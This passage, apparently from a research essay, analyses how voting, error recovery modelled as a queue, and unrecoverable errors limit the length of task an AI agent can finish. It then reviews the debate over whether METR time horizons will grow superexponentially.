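With 99.9% accuracy, the odds that a single vote is correct are 999 to 1, and a lead of three votes raises the odds to about a billion to one. The table shows the effect on the whole puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle without an error | Expected calls to the model |
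|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% | 2.1 million |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3.2 million |

The experiment used a lead of three and GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model even then, and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, so the total number of model calls grows in proportion to s × ln(s). If the model is 99.9% accurate on each move and the target is a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes instead of three, which would raise the number of calls per move by a third. A less accurate model needs more votes. At 90% accuracy, the original puzzle would require a lead of eight and about ten calls per move.

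The low cost depends on voting after every small step. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves before a vote, two answers would rarely agree on all of them, and at 99.9% accuracy per move, the paper's formula gives a cost more than ten thousand times as high. The system must also recognize when two answers are the same. This is easy when each answer names a disc and a peg, but two good paragraphs or two working programs can differ in almost every line.

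Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one at every step, not just on average. Suppose that on one unusual move the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right one wins 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers that to less than 2%.

Shared errors of this kind were the main danger in the experiment. Meyerson and colleagues first ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But with an error rate near one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to rule out a modest overlap. On the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

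The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Long answers were wrong far more often, and a badly formatted answer was often a sign that the model had become confused. Repairing badly formatted answers and counting them as votes would have let more shared errors through.

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and knew the correct move at every point, so they could measure the error rate and choose k in advance. In the running-total exercise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a majority vote helped only a little, probably because the model's errors were less independent. The million-move result shows that a high error rate per call doesn't have to limit the length of a task, if someone can divide the task into steps like those in the Towers of Hanoi.

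When a task doesn't divide so neatly, an agent can attempt all of it several times and a judge can choose the best attempt. Fan and colleagues had agents attempt each of a set of research questions eight times. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the questions. A majority vote chose a right answer for 49% of them, and the best judge, which looked at the individual steps as well as the result, for 64%. Rahman and colleagues used Scout in the same way and raised success on terminal tasks from 82% to 90%, though the gains in software engineering and bioinformatics were only two to three percentage points. Repeating a whole task is safe only if the attempts have no outside effects. For example, if eight agents each draft a letter to a customer, the judge has to choose one before any agent sends its draft.

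## What recovery does to the feasible length of a task

Voting removes errors before they take effect, but more often an agent makes an error, carries on, and repairs it some steps later. It may therefore have several unrepaired errors at once. The length of task it can complete depends on how often it errs, how quickly it repairs errors, and how many it can't undo.

A simple model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, combines these quantities. It is an illustration built from standard results, and nobody has fitted it to data on agents. Errors join a queue at random, and the agent repairs them one at a time while it continues the task. Let a be the average number of new errors per step, and r the average number of repairs per step while any error is outstanding. The agent starts with no errors, and the task succeeds if none is outstanding at the end.

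### Repairing errors faster than making them

If an agent repairs errors more slowly than it makes them (r < a), errors accumulate. An agent that makes two errors and repairs one every hundred steps has about ten unrepaired errors after 1,000 steps and about twenty after 2,000. Its chance of success approaches zero as the task gets longer.

If r is above a, the number of outstanding errors settles into a stable pattern, which the University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012), a set of lecture notes, derives. In the long run, the agent must go from no errors to one as often as it goes from one back to none. If P0 and P1 are the shares of time it spends with no errors and with one, then a × P0 = r × P1, so P1 is a/r times P0. By the same reasoning, two errors are a/r times as likely as one, and so on. The shares must add up to 1, which gives

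P0 = 1 − a/r

The probability of success levels off at 1 − a/r, where a is the rate at which the agent makes errors and r is the rate at which it repairs them. An agent that repairs errors five times as fast as it makes them has an 80% chance of finishing with no errors left, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million.

For an unlimited 50% horizon, the repair rate r must be at least twice the error rate a. If r is only 1.5 times a, success levels off at 33%, even though the agent repairs errors faster than it makes them. An unlimited 80% horizon requires r to be at least 5a, and an unlimited 99% horizon requires 100a. If every step takes a person about the same time, these thresholds also apply to T50, T80 and T99. An agent that makes two errors per hundred steps would need to make two repairs per step to reach the 99% threshold, which is impossible if a repair takes at least one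 step.

### Errors that the agent can't undo

Now suppose that unrecoverable errors also occur, at an average rate of f per step. The chance of avoiding them for n steps is e^(−f × n), so on long tasks

success ≈ (1 − a/r) × e^(−f × n)

This tends to zero as n grows, however small f is. Every horizon is finite again.

On average, the agent in the table makes a recoverable error every 50 steps (a = 0.02), takes ten steps to repair one (r = 0.1), and makes an unrecoverable error every 10,000 steps (f = 0.0001). The figures for short tasks use the exact solution for a queue that starts empty.

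| Steps in the task | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Hazard rate with recovery, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 88% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 37% | 80% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 13% | 79% | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 72% | 0.01% |
| 4,700 | practically zero | 50% | 0.01% |

Recovery raises the 50% horizon from about 35 steps to about 4,700. Halving f then doubles the horizon to 9,400 steps, while doubling the repair rate raises it only to 5,900. Unless f falls, raising the repair rate cannot extend the horizon beyond 6,900 steps.

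By contrast, recovery raises the 80% horizon from 11 steps to only 57. Even without unrecoverable errors, success on long tasks would level off at exactly 80%, and those errors lower it further. Halving f raises the horizon only to 68 steps, but doubling the repair rate raises it to nearly 1,200. Developers could therefore make an agent much more reliable while barely changing its 50% horizon.

### A falling hazard rate with constant skill

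The hazard rate in the table falls by a factor of about 200, although a, r and f stay constant. At the start, the agent has nothing to repair, so each new error lowers its chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors. After about 100 steps, repairs nearly balance new errors, and the success curve falls mostly because of unrecoverable errors. A falling hazard, like the one in Hamilton's fits to METR's data, can therefore result from recovery even if the agent gets no better at the task as it goes.

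The queue model can also reproduce the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons. For the six recent agents in Metavert's figures, the 50% horizon is 4.3 to 10.3 times the 80% horizon. On long tasks, the formula gives the same ratios if r is between about 6 and 13 times a. In the worked example, where r is only 5 times a, the ratio is over 80.

This match is weak evidence, because differences in difficulty between tasks also flatten a success curve. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs is tentative evidence against recovery as the main explanation, because it suggests that the leading models' hazard rises within a task, whereas the hazard in the queue falls.

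### Other mathematical models

Miranda's model has only two states, on course and off course, so the agent never has more than one error to repair. The agent's long-run chance of being on course is r/(a + r). *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same kind of limit for a model that repeatedly revises its answer to one question. If each revision repairs a wrong answer 30% of the time and spoils a right one 5% of the time, accuracy approaches 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, so revising would make a model that started at 95% less accurate.

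Another standard queueing model has a server for every customer. An agent that fit this model would work on all its outstanding errors at once, as a team of sub-agents might. Its long-run chance of having no outstanding errors would then be e^(−a/r).

| How repair works | Long-run success | r needed for 50% | r needed for 80% | r needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error at a time | 1 − a/r | 2a | 5a | 100a |
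| All errors at once | e^(−a/r) | 1.4a | 4.5a | 99.5a |
| At most one error exists | r/(a + r) | a | 4a | 99a |

The three models give nearly the same results when reliability is high, because an agent that is almost always free of errors rarely has two at once. Their results differ when repair is slow, because errors pile up without limit only if the agent repairs them one at a time. The claim that success collapses when r falls below a therefore depends on an untested assumption about how agents repair errors.

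*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* has the published model closest to the one above. In that model, an agent is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. In an example with invented numbers, a clean agent has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If a contaminated agent's chance of recovering rises from zero to 25% per step, the share of runs that survive 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 60%. The length that half the runs survive grows from 44 steps to about 150, and even the highest recovery rate the model allows only raises it to about 475.

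In this model, repairing faster also prevents unrecoverable failures, because errors have less time to become permanent. In the queue, by contrast, f does not depend on r. The three-state version is more realistic for errors such as a wrong figure in a draft, which is harmless until someone sends the draft. The paper concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. But with a 25% recovery rate, halving the chance of contamination helps about as much as doubling the chance of recovery.

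In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le present software for fitting such models. It groups the steps of recorded runs into states, estimates the chance of moving from each state to another, and tests whether those chances depend on earlier states or change during a run. They measure reliability as the chance that an agent succeeds within a given number of steps. This chance rises with the number of steps because more steps mean a larger step budget for the same task, not a longer task. They tested the method on seven controlled collections of runs and left testing on raw records from two common agent benchmarks for later work.

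Other papers define similar models without estimating their parameters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models reasoning as random movement between correct and wrong states, with repeated checks, and calls the model's adequacy an empirical question. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) models an error that can shrink after self-correction and leaves estimating the model's parameters to future work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists the growth of errors over long runs as an open question.

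Khanal and colleagues claim that correlated errors make long tasks fail more often, but they base this on an incorrect bound in their appendix. They infer that error-free runs must be rarer when the number of errors has a larger variance. If two steps each fail 10% of the time and always fail together, their formula gives at most a 75% chance that both succeed, but the actual chance is 90%.

### What would break the queue

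The queue assumes that the agent notices every recoverable error. An error the agent never notices stays until the end, so it has the same effect as an unrecoverable one. If the agent in the worked example misses 1% of its recoverable errors, its 50% horizon falls from 4,700 steps to about 1,600. If it misses 10%, the horizon falls to about 240. Real agents probably miss more than that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

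Repairs can also add errors. If a share h of repairs each introduce a new error, the agent's effective repair rate is r × (1 − h). In the worked example, success levels off at 50% instead of 80% if h is 60%, and errors keep accumulating if h is above 80%. For example, an agent adds an error when it pays a bill again because it never received the confirmation. In another test that the same paper cites, naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials.

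Agents also damage correct work. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) found that coding agents reviewing clean changes on their own nearly always edited something, but stopped when an external checker reported no problems. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains why this matters more for accurate models. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, and a revision repairs 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 2% of the right ones, the model gains 1.5 percentage points of accuracy from the repairs and loses 1.9 from the new errors.

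If errors make further errors more likely, the agent has to repair errors faster than this higher rate. Let a be the error rate when no errors are outstanding, b the error rate when at least one is, and r the repair rate. Ignoring unrecoverable errors, the success rate on a long task levels off at (r − b) / (r − b + a). With a = 0.02 and r = 0.1, this is 67% if b is 0.06 and 50% if b is 0.08. If b is 0.1 or more, errors accumulate, even though r is five times a.

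*ChainSWE* (2026) has agents fix several bugs in the same code, building either on their own earlier patches or on correct ones. Agents building on their own patches failed 663 times on the second and third bugs. In 48% of those failures, the agent fixed the same bug when the earlier patches were correct. The share was 43% on the second bug and 52% on the third. The paper attributes all the failures in this 48% to the agent's accumulated errors, but an agent whose results vary between runs would produce some of them by chance. The figures also combine inherited errors with new ones.

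The repair rate is unlikely to be constant either. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents on the smallest workload recovered from 84.4% of failures within three further checks. At a constant rate, they would have recovered from nearly 99% within seven, but the actual figure was 87.9%. Some failures are easy to repair, while others almost never get repaired and so act like unrecoverable ones. On a workload about sixteen times larger, recovery within seven checks fell to 73%, so the r measured on short tasks is too high for long ones.

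Some agents recover more often from later errors. Duan and colleagues found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. The agent may have learned to repair that type of error, or that type may be easier to repair.

### Budgets and final checks

The queue lets the agent repair errors without delaying its work. If the agent instead has to pause the task for repairs, and errs as often while repairing as while working, only a fraction 1 − a/r of its steps advance the task. At a = 0.02 and r = 0.1, a 4,700-step task would take about 5,900 steps. At r = 0.025, it would take 23,500. An agent with a fixed budget could therefore run out of steps even when r is well above a.

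A person who checks the agent's work has limits too. *Queue & AI* (2026) applies queueing theory to work that AI drafts quickly and people check slowly, and shows how faster drafting can slow the whole workflow if it leads to more rework. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates a team that looks for bugs through tests, code review and a security audit. In the simulation, reviews become less effective as each reviewing agent has more features to review, so r falls as work piles up.

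A final check changes the thresholds far more. If the agent finishes the work and then spends m steps only on repairs, without adding errors, the chance that an error remains falls to (a/r) × e^(−(r − a) × m). In the worked example, 38 steps of checking raise the 80% ceiling to 99%, so the agent can reach 99% without r being 100 times a. Even an agent with r below a could fix its accumulated errors, though with a = 0.02 and r = 0.01, it would need about as many steps for checking as for the work.

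With an unlimited final check, only unrecoverable and unnoticed errors limit the horizon. The agent in the example would have a 50% horizon of 6,900 steps and a 99% horizon of about 100. A final check is less useful if it misses errors. *Fixed or Deleted?* describes a defect that required corrections to four calls. Anthropic's Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs when it worked alone, but when a checker pointed to one call, Haiku fixed only that call.

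### What an experiment would have to measure

To test the queue model, researchers would need to measure a, r and f for the same agent on the same tasks. They would also need to know what share of errors the agent never notices, how often its repairs cause new errors, and whether an uncorrected error makes the task fail. Published studies report some of these quantities, but none reports all of them.

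*Between the Commits* (2026) gives a partial error rate for a codebase written entirely by AI. The AI generated code 105 times, and in 15 of those cases (14.3%) it introduced errors that it corrected before permanently saving the change. Eight of the 15 cases involved errors in the tests, four involved errors in the code itself, and three involved failures to update the tests. The true error rate is higher, because the count leaves out errors the AI didn't catch.

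*ReflectPO* (2026) defines nearly the measures needed for recovery, including the share of steps with errors and the share of those errors that the agent later repairs. Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps. This percentage is the chance that an error is ever repaired, whereas r also depends on how long the repair takes.

Duan and colleagues found that half of the errors agents repaired on desktop tasks took no more than two steps to fix, which would correspond to an r of about 0.35 if the rate were constant. But the slowest repair took 78 steps, far longer than that constant rate would allow. Agents left 45% of their errors on these tasks unrepaired. If 45% of the errors in the worked example were permanent and fatal, its 50% horizon would be only about 65 steps, compared with 35 steps without any recovery.

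However, agents sometimes complete a task without repairing their errors. In the same study, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every recorded error, 18% when they repaired some, and 20.6% when they repaired none. In one environment of *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from 129 saved states, 40 of the 84 successful continuations also left the original error in place. Counting all errors would therefore make *a* too high, while counting only the errors that agents correct would make it too low.

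A better model will not necessarily have both a lower a and a higher r. Chen and colleagues describe an older comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7%. The stronger model's remaining errors may have been the hardest to recognise. That model still ended up with far fewer errors, but extrapolating the two rates separately would have overstated its progress.

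A direct experiment could plant known errors at random points in tasks of several lengths, in an environment where software can check the true state after every step. The time until each planted error disappears would give the correction rate r, and would show whether r falls as errors age or accumulate. New errors in runs without planted ones would give the error rate a, and comparing the two sets of runs would show whether errors cause more errors. The rate of unrecoverable errors, f, would be hardest to measure. At one unrecoverable error per 10,000 steps, a hundred runs of 1,000 steps would contain only about ten, so the estimate could easily be wrong by half. The 50% horizon would be uncertain by a similar factor.

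## Must horizons eventually grow faster than exponentially?

In the queue model, even rare unrecoverable errors keep every horizon finite. But in an appendix to METR's paper, Kwa and colleagues argue that horizons must eventually become infinite. Their argument doesn't depend on how errors arise. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI that can do everything human experts can do.

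Suppose an AGI succeeds at least half the time on any task that experts can do, however long the task takes them. Its 50% horizon is then infinite. An exponential trend can't reach that point, because it gives a finite horizon on every date. So if such an AGI ever arrives, horizons must first grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa calls this a good argument. But it assumes AGI will arrive. Someone who trusts the exponential trend could just as logically conclude that AGI won't arrive. The argument also gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who thought a one-month horizon was enough for AGI would have to wait longer if AGI requires an infinite one.

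### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies more on an intuition about skills, which one of its forecasters explained in a reply to Jacob Hilton of the AI safety research organisation ARC. A ten-hour programming task often requires more planning and searching for subtle bugs, and more consistent error correction, than a one-hour task. But going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks seems to require almost no new skills, since anyone who could make steady progress on a very hard problem for a million years would already have them. If so, later doublings of the time horizon should take less effort than earlier ones.

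Hilton doubts that any skill lets people do projects of any length. He thinks a project of ten million person-years could be harder than ten projects of one million, because someone has to combine the ten intricate results. He compares the opposite intuition to the claim that a chess program needs fewer new skills to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500, which progress in chess has not supported. The forecaster replied that 3400 is far beyond any human player, whereas an AI that does million-year tasks would only be about as good as the best people.

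A model that Hilton proposed to explain the shape of METR's success curves also shows how each doubling of the horizon could stay equally hard. A long task has more sub-tasks than a short one, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. In the model, the difficulties of a task's sub-tasks are n random numbers, and the AI's ability is the highest of m random numbers from the same distribution. The AI succeeds if its ability exceeds the difficulty of the hardest sub-task. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is m / (m + n). If n is proportional to the time a human needs for the task, this is METR's formula with β = 1. At the 50% horizon, n equals m, so doubling the horizon requires doubling m, whether the horizon is an hour or a decade.

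The available data fit this picture better than the intuition about skills, but they don't cover tasks long enough to show which is right. Fithian found that, for tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises close to linearly with the logarithm of human time, with no sign of levelling off. But METR's longest tasks take humans around 30 hours, and the intuition is mainly about far longer ones.

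Error correction is plausibly one skill that helps at many task lengths. In the queue example, it lengthened the 50% horizon more than a hundredfold. If an agent learned it quickly, its horizon would grow very fast until unrecoverable errors became the limit.

### How the AI Futures Project models it

The AI Futures Project expresses the intuition as a number, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", or d for short. In the simplest version, each doubling of the horizon takes d times as long as the one before. If d is 1, growth is exponential. If d is 0.92 and the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.7 months and the third 3.4. The time for n doublings is

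4 × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = 4 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take only 4 / (1 − d) months. This is 50 months at d = 0.92 and about 27 months at d = 0.85. The table starts from a 12-hour horizon, roughly that of the best models in early 2026.

| d | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time until the horizon is infinite |
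|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 hours | 770 hours | never |
| 0.96 | 105 hours | 1,270 hours | 100 months |
| 0.92 | 117 hours | 2,800 hours | 50 months |
| 0.85 | 154 hours | 221,000 hours (110 working years) | 27 months |

The date of divergence is very sensitive to d because it depends on the small difference between d and 1. Raising d from 0.92 to 0.96 doubles the wait, and raising it to 0.99 extends the wait to 33 years. Kwa reports in the note for METR that changing this parameter can move the model's date for an Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data on the parameter.

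The forecasters' original forecast gave equal weight to exponential and superexponential growth. A later version added an option for horizons to grow exponentially up to some point and superexponentially afterwards. The forecaster who replied to Hilton called this option fairly ad hoc.

The group's newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. Much of the change comes from a different assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research before it fully automates coding. Such a speed-up could make horizons grow faster than exponentially even if d were 1. Kwa and colleagues also expect AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, but they expect limits on computing power to slow the trend somewhat.

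### Can a horizon really be infinite?

The argument about AGI compares AIs with experts, but METR defines its horizon by a fixed success rate, such as 50%, even on tasks where people succeed less often. An AI could therefore outperform experts at every task length and still have a finite horizon. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in its forecast, in a passage that a commenter quoted to Hilton. It added that horizons might still become extremely large, which would lend some support to superexponential growth.

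The forecaster later thought, tentatively, that an AGI would have an infinite horizon on a version of METR's suite with no ambiguous or faulty tasks. If the suite included such tasks, success would fall at long lengths for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. A METR researcher replied that if METR found that faulty tasks were the problem, it could change the fitted curve or the method so that the horizon would reflect how much work an AI can replace before a person has to step in.

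Hilton objects that removing faulty tasks isn't enough, because almost any practical system has some chance of error. Suppose an AI completes million-year tasks 99% of the time. A ten-million-year task is at least as hard as ten of those in a row, so the AI would complete it at most about 90% of the time. If every million years carried the same independent risk, its 50% horizon would be finite, at about 69 million years. In the queue model, the horizon would be infinite only if the rate of unrecoverable errors reached zero or kept falling as tasks got longer.

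The forecaster said this was the main reason he doubted that horizons would ever diverge. But he also found it hard to believe that the most intelligent AI possible would have only a 0.00001% chance of success on tasks of some length. In the example above, the AI's success rate does fall that low, but only on tasks of about 1.6 billion years, which are too long to matter for any practical question.

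The objection is strong against an infinite horizon but weak against superexponential growth over the next few years, because doubling times could shorten until the horizon reached centuries and then lengthen.

The meaning of such long horizons is also unclear. In the note for METR, Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR's suite can't be used to test this because its tasks are self-contained, while most work lasting months involves other people. METR also bases a task's length on how long successful attempts took. Everyone else who tried a problem that took its solver ten years may have failed, so an AI with a 50% horizon of ten years could already be well ahead of human experts.

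### Hilton's case against extrapolating the acceleration

Hilton thinks superexponential growth is fairly likely eventually, because AI will speed up AI research. But he objects to inferring this from METR's existing measurements, and considers it unreasonable to give a superexponential fit to those measurements more than about 5% weight.

Hilton's main reason is that the recent acceleration has an obvious temporary cause, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a low starting point, which must slow once this training makes up a large share of developers' costs. Another new technique could cause another acceleration, but the shape of the current one can't be used to predict when. He also thought that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough to affect the graph.

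He also gives a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. An AI that learns from whether it completed a task gets feedback half as often if the task is twice as long. Doubling its horizon should therefore take about twice the computing power for training. If that computing power grows exponentially, the horizon should too.

Hilton therefore recommends using the last year's trend to forecast one year ahead, and the last five years' trend to forecast five years ahead. The AI Futures forecaster mostly agreed with him about the data, and said the data don't help much in distinguishing exponential from superexponential growth. AI Futures gave weight to superexponential growth for conceptual reasons, mainly the intuition about skills.

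In a later post, Hilton asks whether mathematics might contradict his theoretical argument. He quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who observed that the problems AI could solve took people about ten times longer each year, going from school problems that take a mathematician five seconds to Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes. Brown had expected that AI would not solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, until perhaps 2028, but says it did so much sooner.

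Hilton would treat a confirmed break in the trend as substantial evidence against his argument, but he wants a careful study first. Announced solutions give little information about how many similar problems AI failed to solve, and a single success can't establish a 50% horizon. He also notes that a mathematics index from the research group Epoch has not accelerated.

One reply to the post dates the earlier milestones by when models reached about 83% accuracy. By this measure, AI reached one-minute problems in September 2024, ten-minute problems in December 2024 and 100-minute problems in July 2025. Both increases were much faster than Brown's tenfold a year, but the second took seven months, compared with three for the first. These intervals don't show doublings getting shorter, though two are too few to establish a trend.

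### Measuring AI against people

If human success also falls with task length, we could compare an AI with people at each length instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the length at which an AI's success curve crosses the human one. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, and the people METR tested had one of 98 minutes. But GPT-5's success rate fell faster with length, so it did better than people only on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, where the curves crossed at a success rate of about 36%.

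To find the crossing on METR's curves, set the AI's odds of success, (T₁ / t)^β₁, equal to the human odds, (T₂ / t)^β₂. Here T₁ and T₂ are the two 50% horizons, and β₁ and β₂ are the slopes. Taking logarithms gives

ln(t) = (β₁ × ln(T₁) − β₂ × ln(T₂)) / (β₁ − β₂)

If the AI's slope falls to the human value, the denominator becomes zero. If the AI also has the longer 50% horizon, it is better than people at every task length and the crossing is infinite. This can happen even if the AI's success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, so the objection that no system is perfectly reliable doesn't apply to this measure.

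The post estimates that the crossing doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It also uses a statistical score that penalises extra parameters to compare exponential curves with hyperbolic ones, which become infinite on a definite date. The hyperbolic curve got 99% of the weight for the crossing but only 45% for METR's 50% horizon. The post warns that these weights depend heavily on which models the analysis includes, and its analysis omits GPT-2 and GPT-3.

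The result for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, appeared to confirm the hyperbolic curve. Its crossing was at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the post, that figure shouldn't be taken literally. Opus 4.5 had a slope of about 0.58 and the human slope was about 0.55, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. With a slope of 0.65, the crossing for Opus 4.5 would be at roughly one working year.

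In METR's later figures, which use the revised tasks and include the correction of March 2026, Opus 4.5 has horizons of 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. These imply a slope of 0.77, and with that slope its curve would cross the original human curve at about 70 hours. The comparison is rough because the human curve comes from the original tasks, but it suggests that the apparent divergence depended on a small and uncertain difference in slope.

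Failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve and thereby move the crossing further out, so a flat slope isn't purely an advantage. The post notes that Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks, and a commenter suspected that surprisingly poor performance on those tasks caused its unusual result.

The human curve is the weakest part of the method. Kwa and colleagues measured a human horizon of about one and a half hours, but they would have expected about eight, because METR's testers could work for up to eight hours per task. They attribute the low figure partly to a payment scheme that encouraged testers to guess quickly or to give up on a task for one with better expected earnings. Some testers also lacked the expertise a task required. The fitted curve gives humans a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks and about 7% on tasks that take a working month (167 hours),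 but the 7% is an extrapolation well beyond the tasks people did.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* tests how much this matters by assuming that better-motivated people would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks. The crossing for Opus 4.5 then falls from 444 billion minutes to 36, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected date at which AI surpasses people at every length moves much less, from September to December 2026. If people succeeded on 80% of 16-hour tasks, the date would be April 2027. All three dates assume that the hyperbolic curve is right, so their similarity shouldn't inspire much confidence. When the post instead extrapolates the trend in slopes, AI matches the measured human slope only around 2029, with wide error bounds.

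### Three patterns of faster growth

People who say that progress is accelerating may mean any of three patterns, and these lead to very different forecasts.

The doubling time may fall once, for example from seven months to four, and then stay constant. On a logarithmic scale, the trend would have one bend, which alone is no reason to expect another. A new training method could cause such a change, and the trend could later return to its old slope, as Hilton expects.

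Alternatively, doublings may keep getting shorter without the horizon ever becoming infinite. Suppose they take 4 months, then 2, then 1⅓, then 1, so that the nth doubling takes 4/n months. The total time grows without limit with each doubling added, so the horizon is finite on every date. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, which is a curve of this general kind, but did not use it because a plain exponential already fitted their 12 leading models very well and an extra parameter would probably have fitted noise.

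The horizon diverges in finite time only if doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into that time. This happens if each doubling takes a constant fraction d < 1 of the time of the one before. It doesn't happen if the nth doubling takes 4/n months, but growth on that schedule can be faster at first. If the first doubling takes 4 months in both cases, twenty doublings take about 14 months on the 4/n schedule and about 41 months at d = 0.92.

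The data offer some support for a switch to a faster exponential. Measured doubling times are shorter for models released since 2024 than for the full series, and OpenAI's o3 had a significantly longer horizon than the long-run trend predicted. But Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models for 2024 and 2025, and wrote that the difference in trend might be noise.

The data can't yet show whether doublings are still getting shorter. In the table above, the horizon after one year is only 22% longer with d at 0.92 than with d at 1. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that changed some recent models' horizons by almost as much. The error bars are wider still. METR's original 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

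Measurements cannot show divergence directly, because every measured horizon is finite. Researchers could only look for the progressively shorter doubling times that would lead to it. After two years, the horizon in the table is 770 hours if d is 1 and 2,800 hours if d is 0.92, a gap that a good test could detect. But that test would need tasks that take one person about five months to a year and a half, and METR considers its suite's measurements unreliable above 16 hours.
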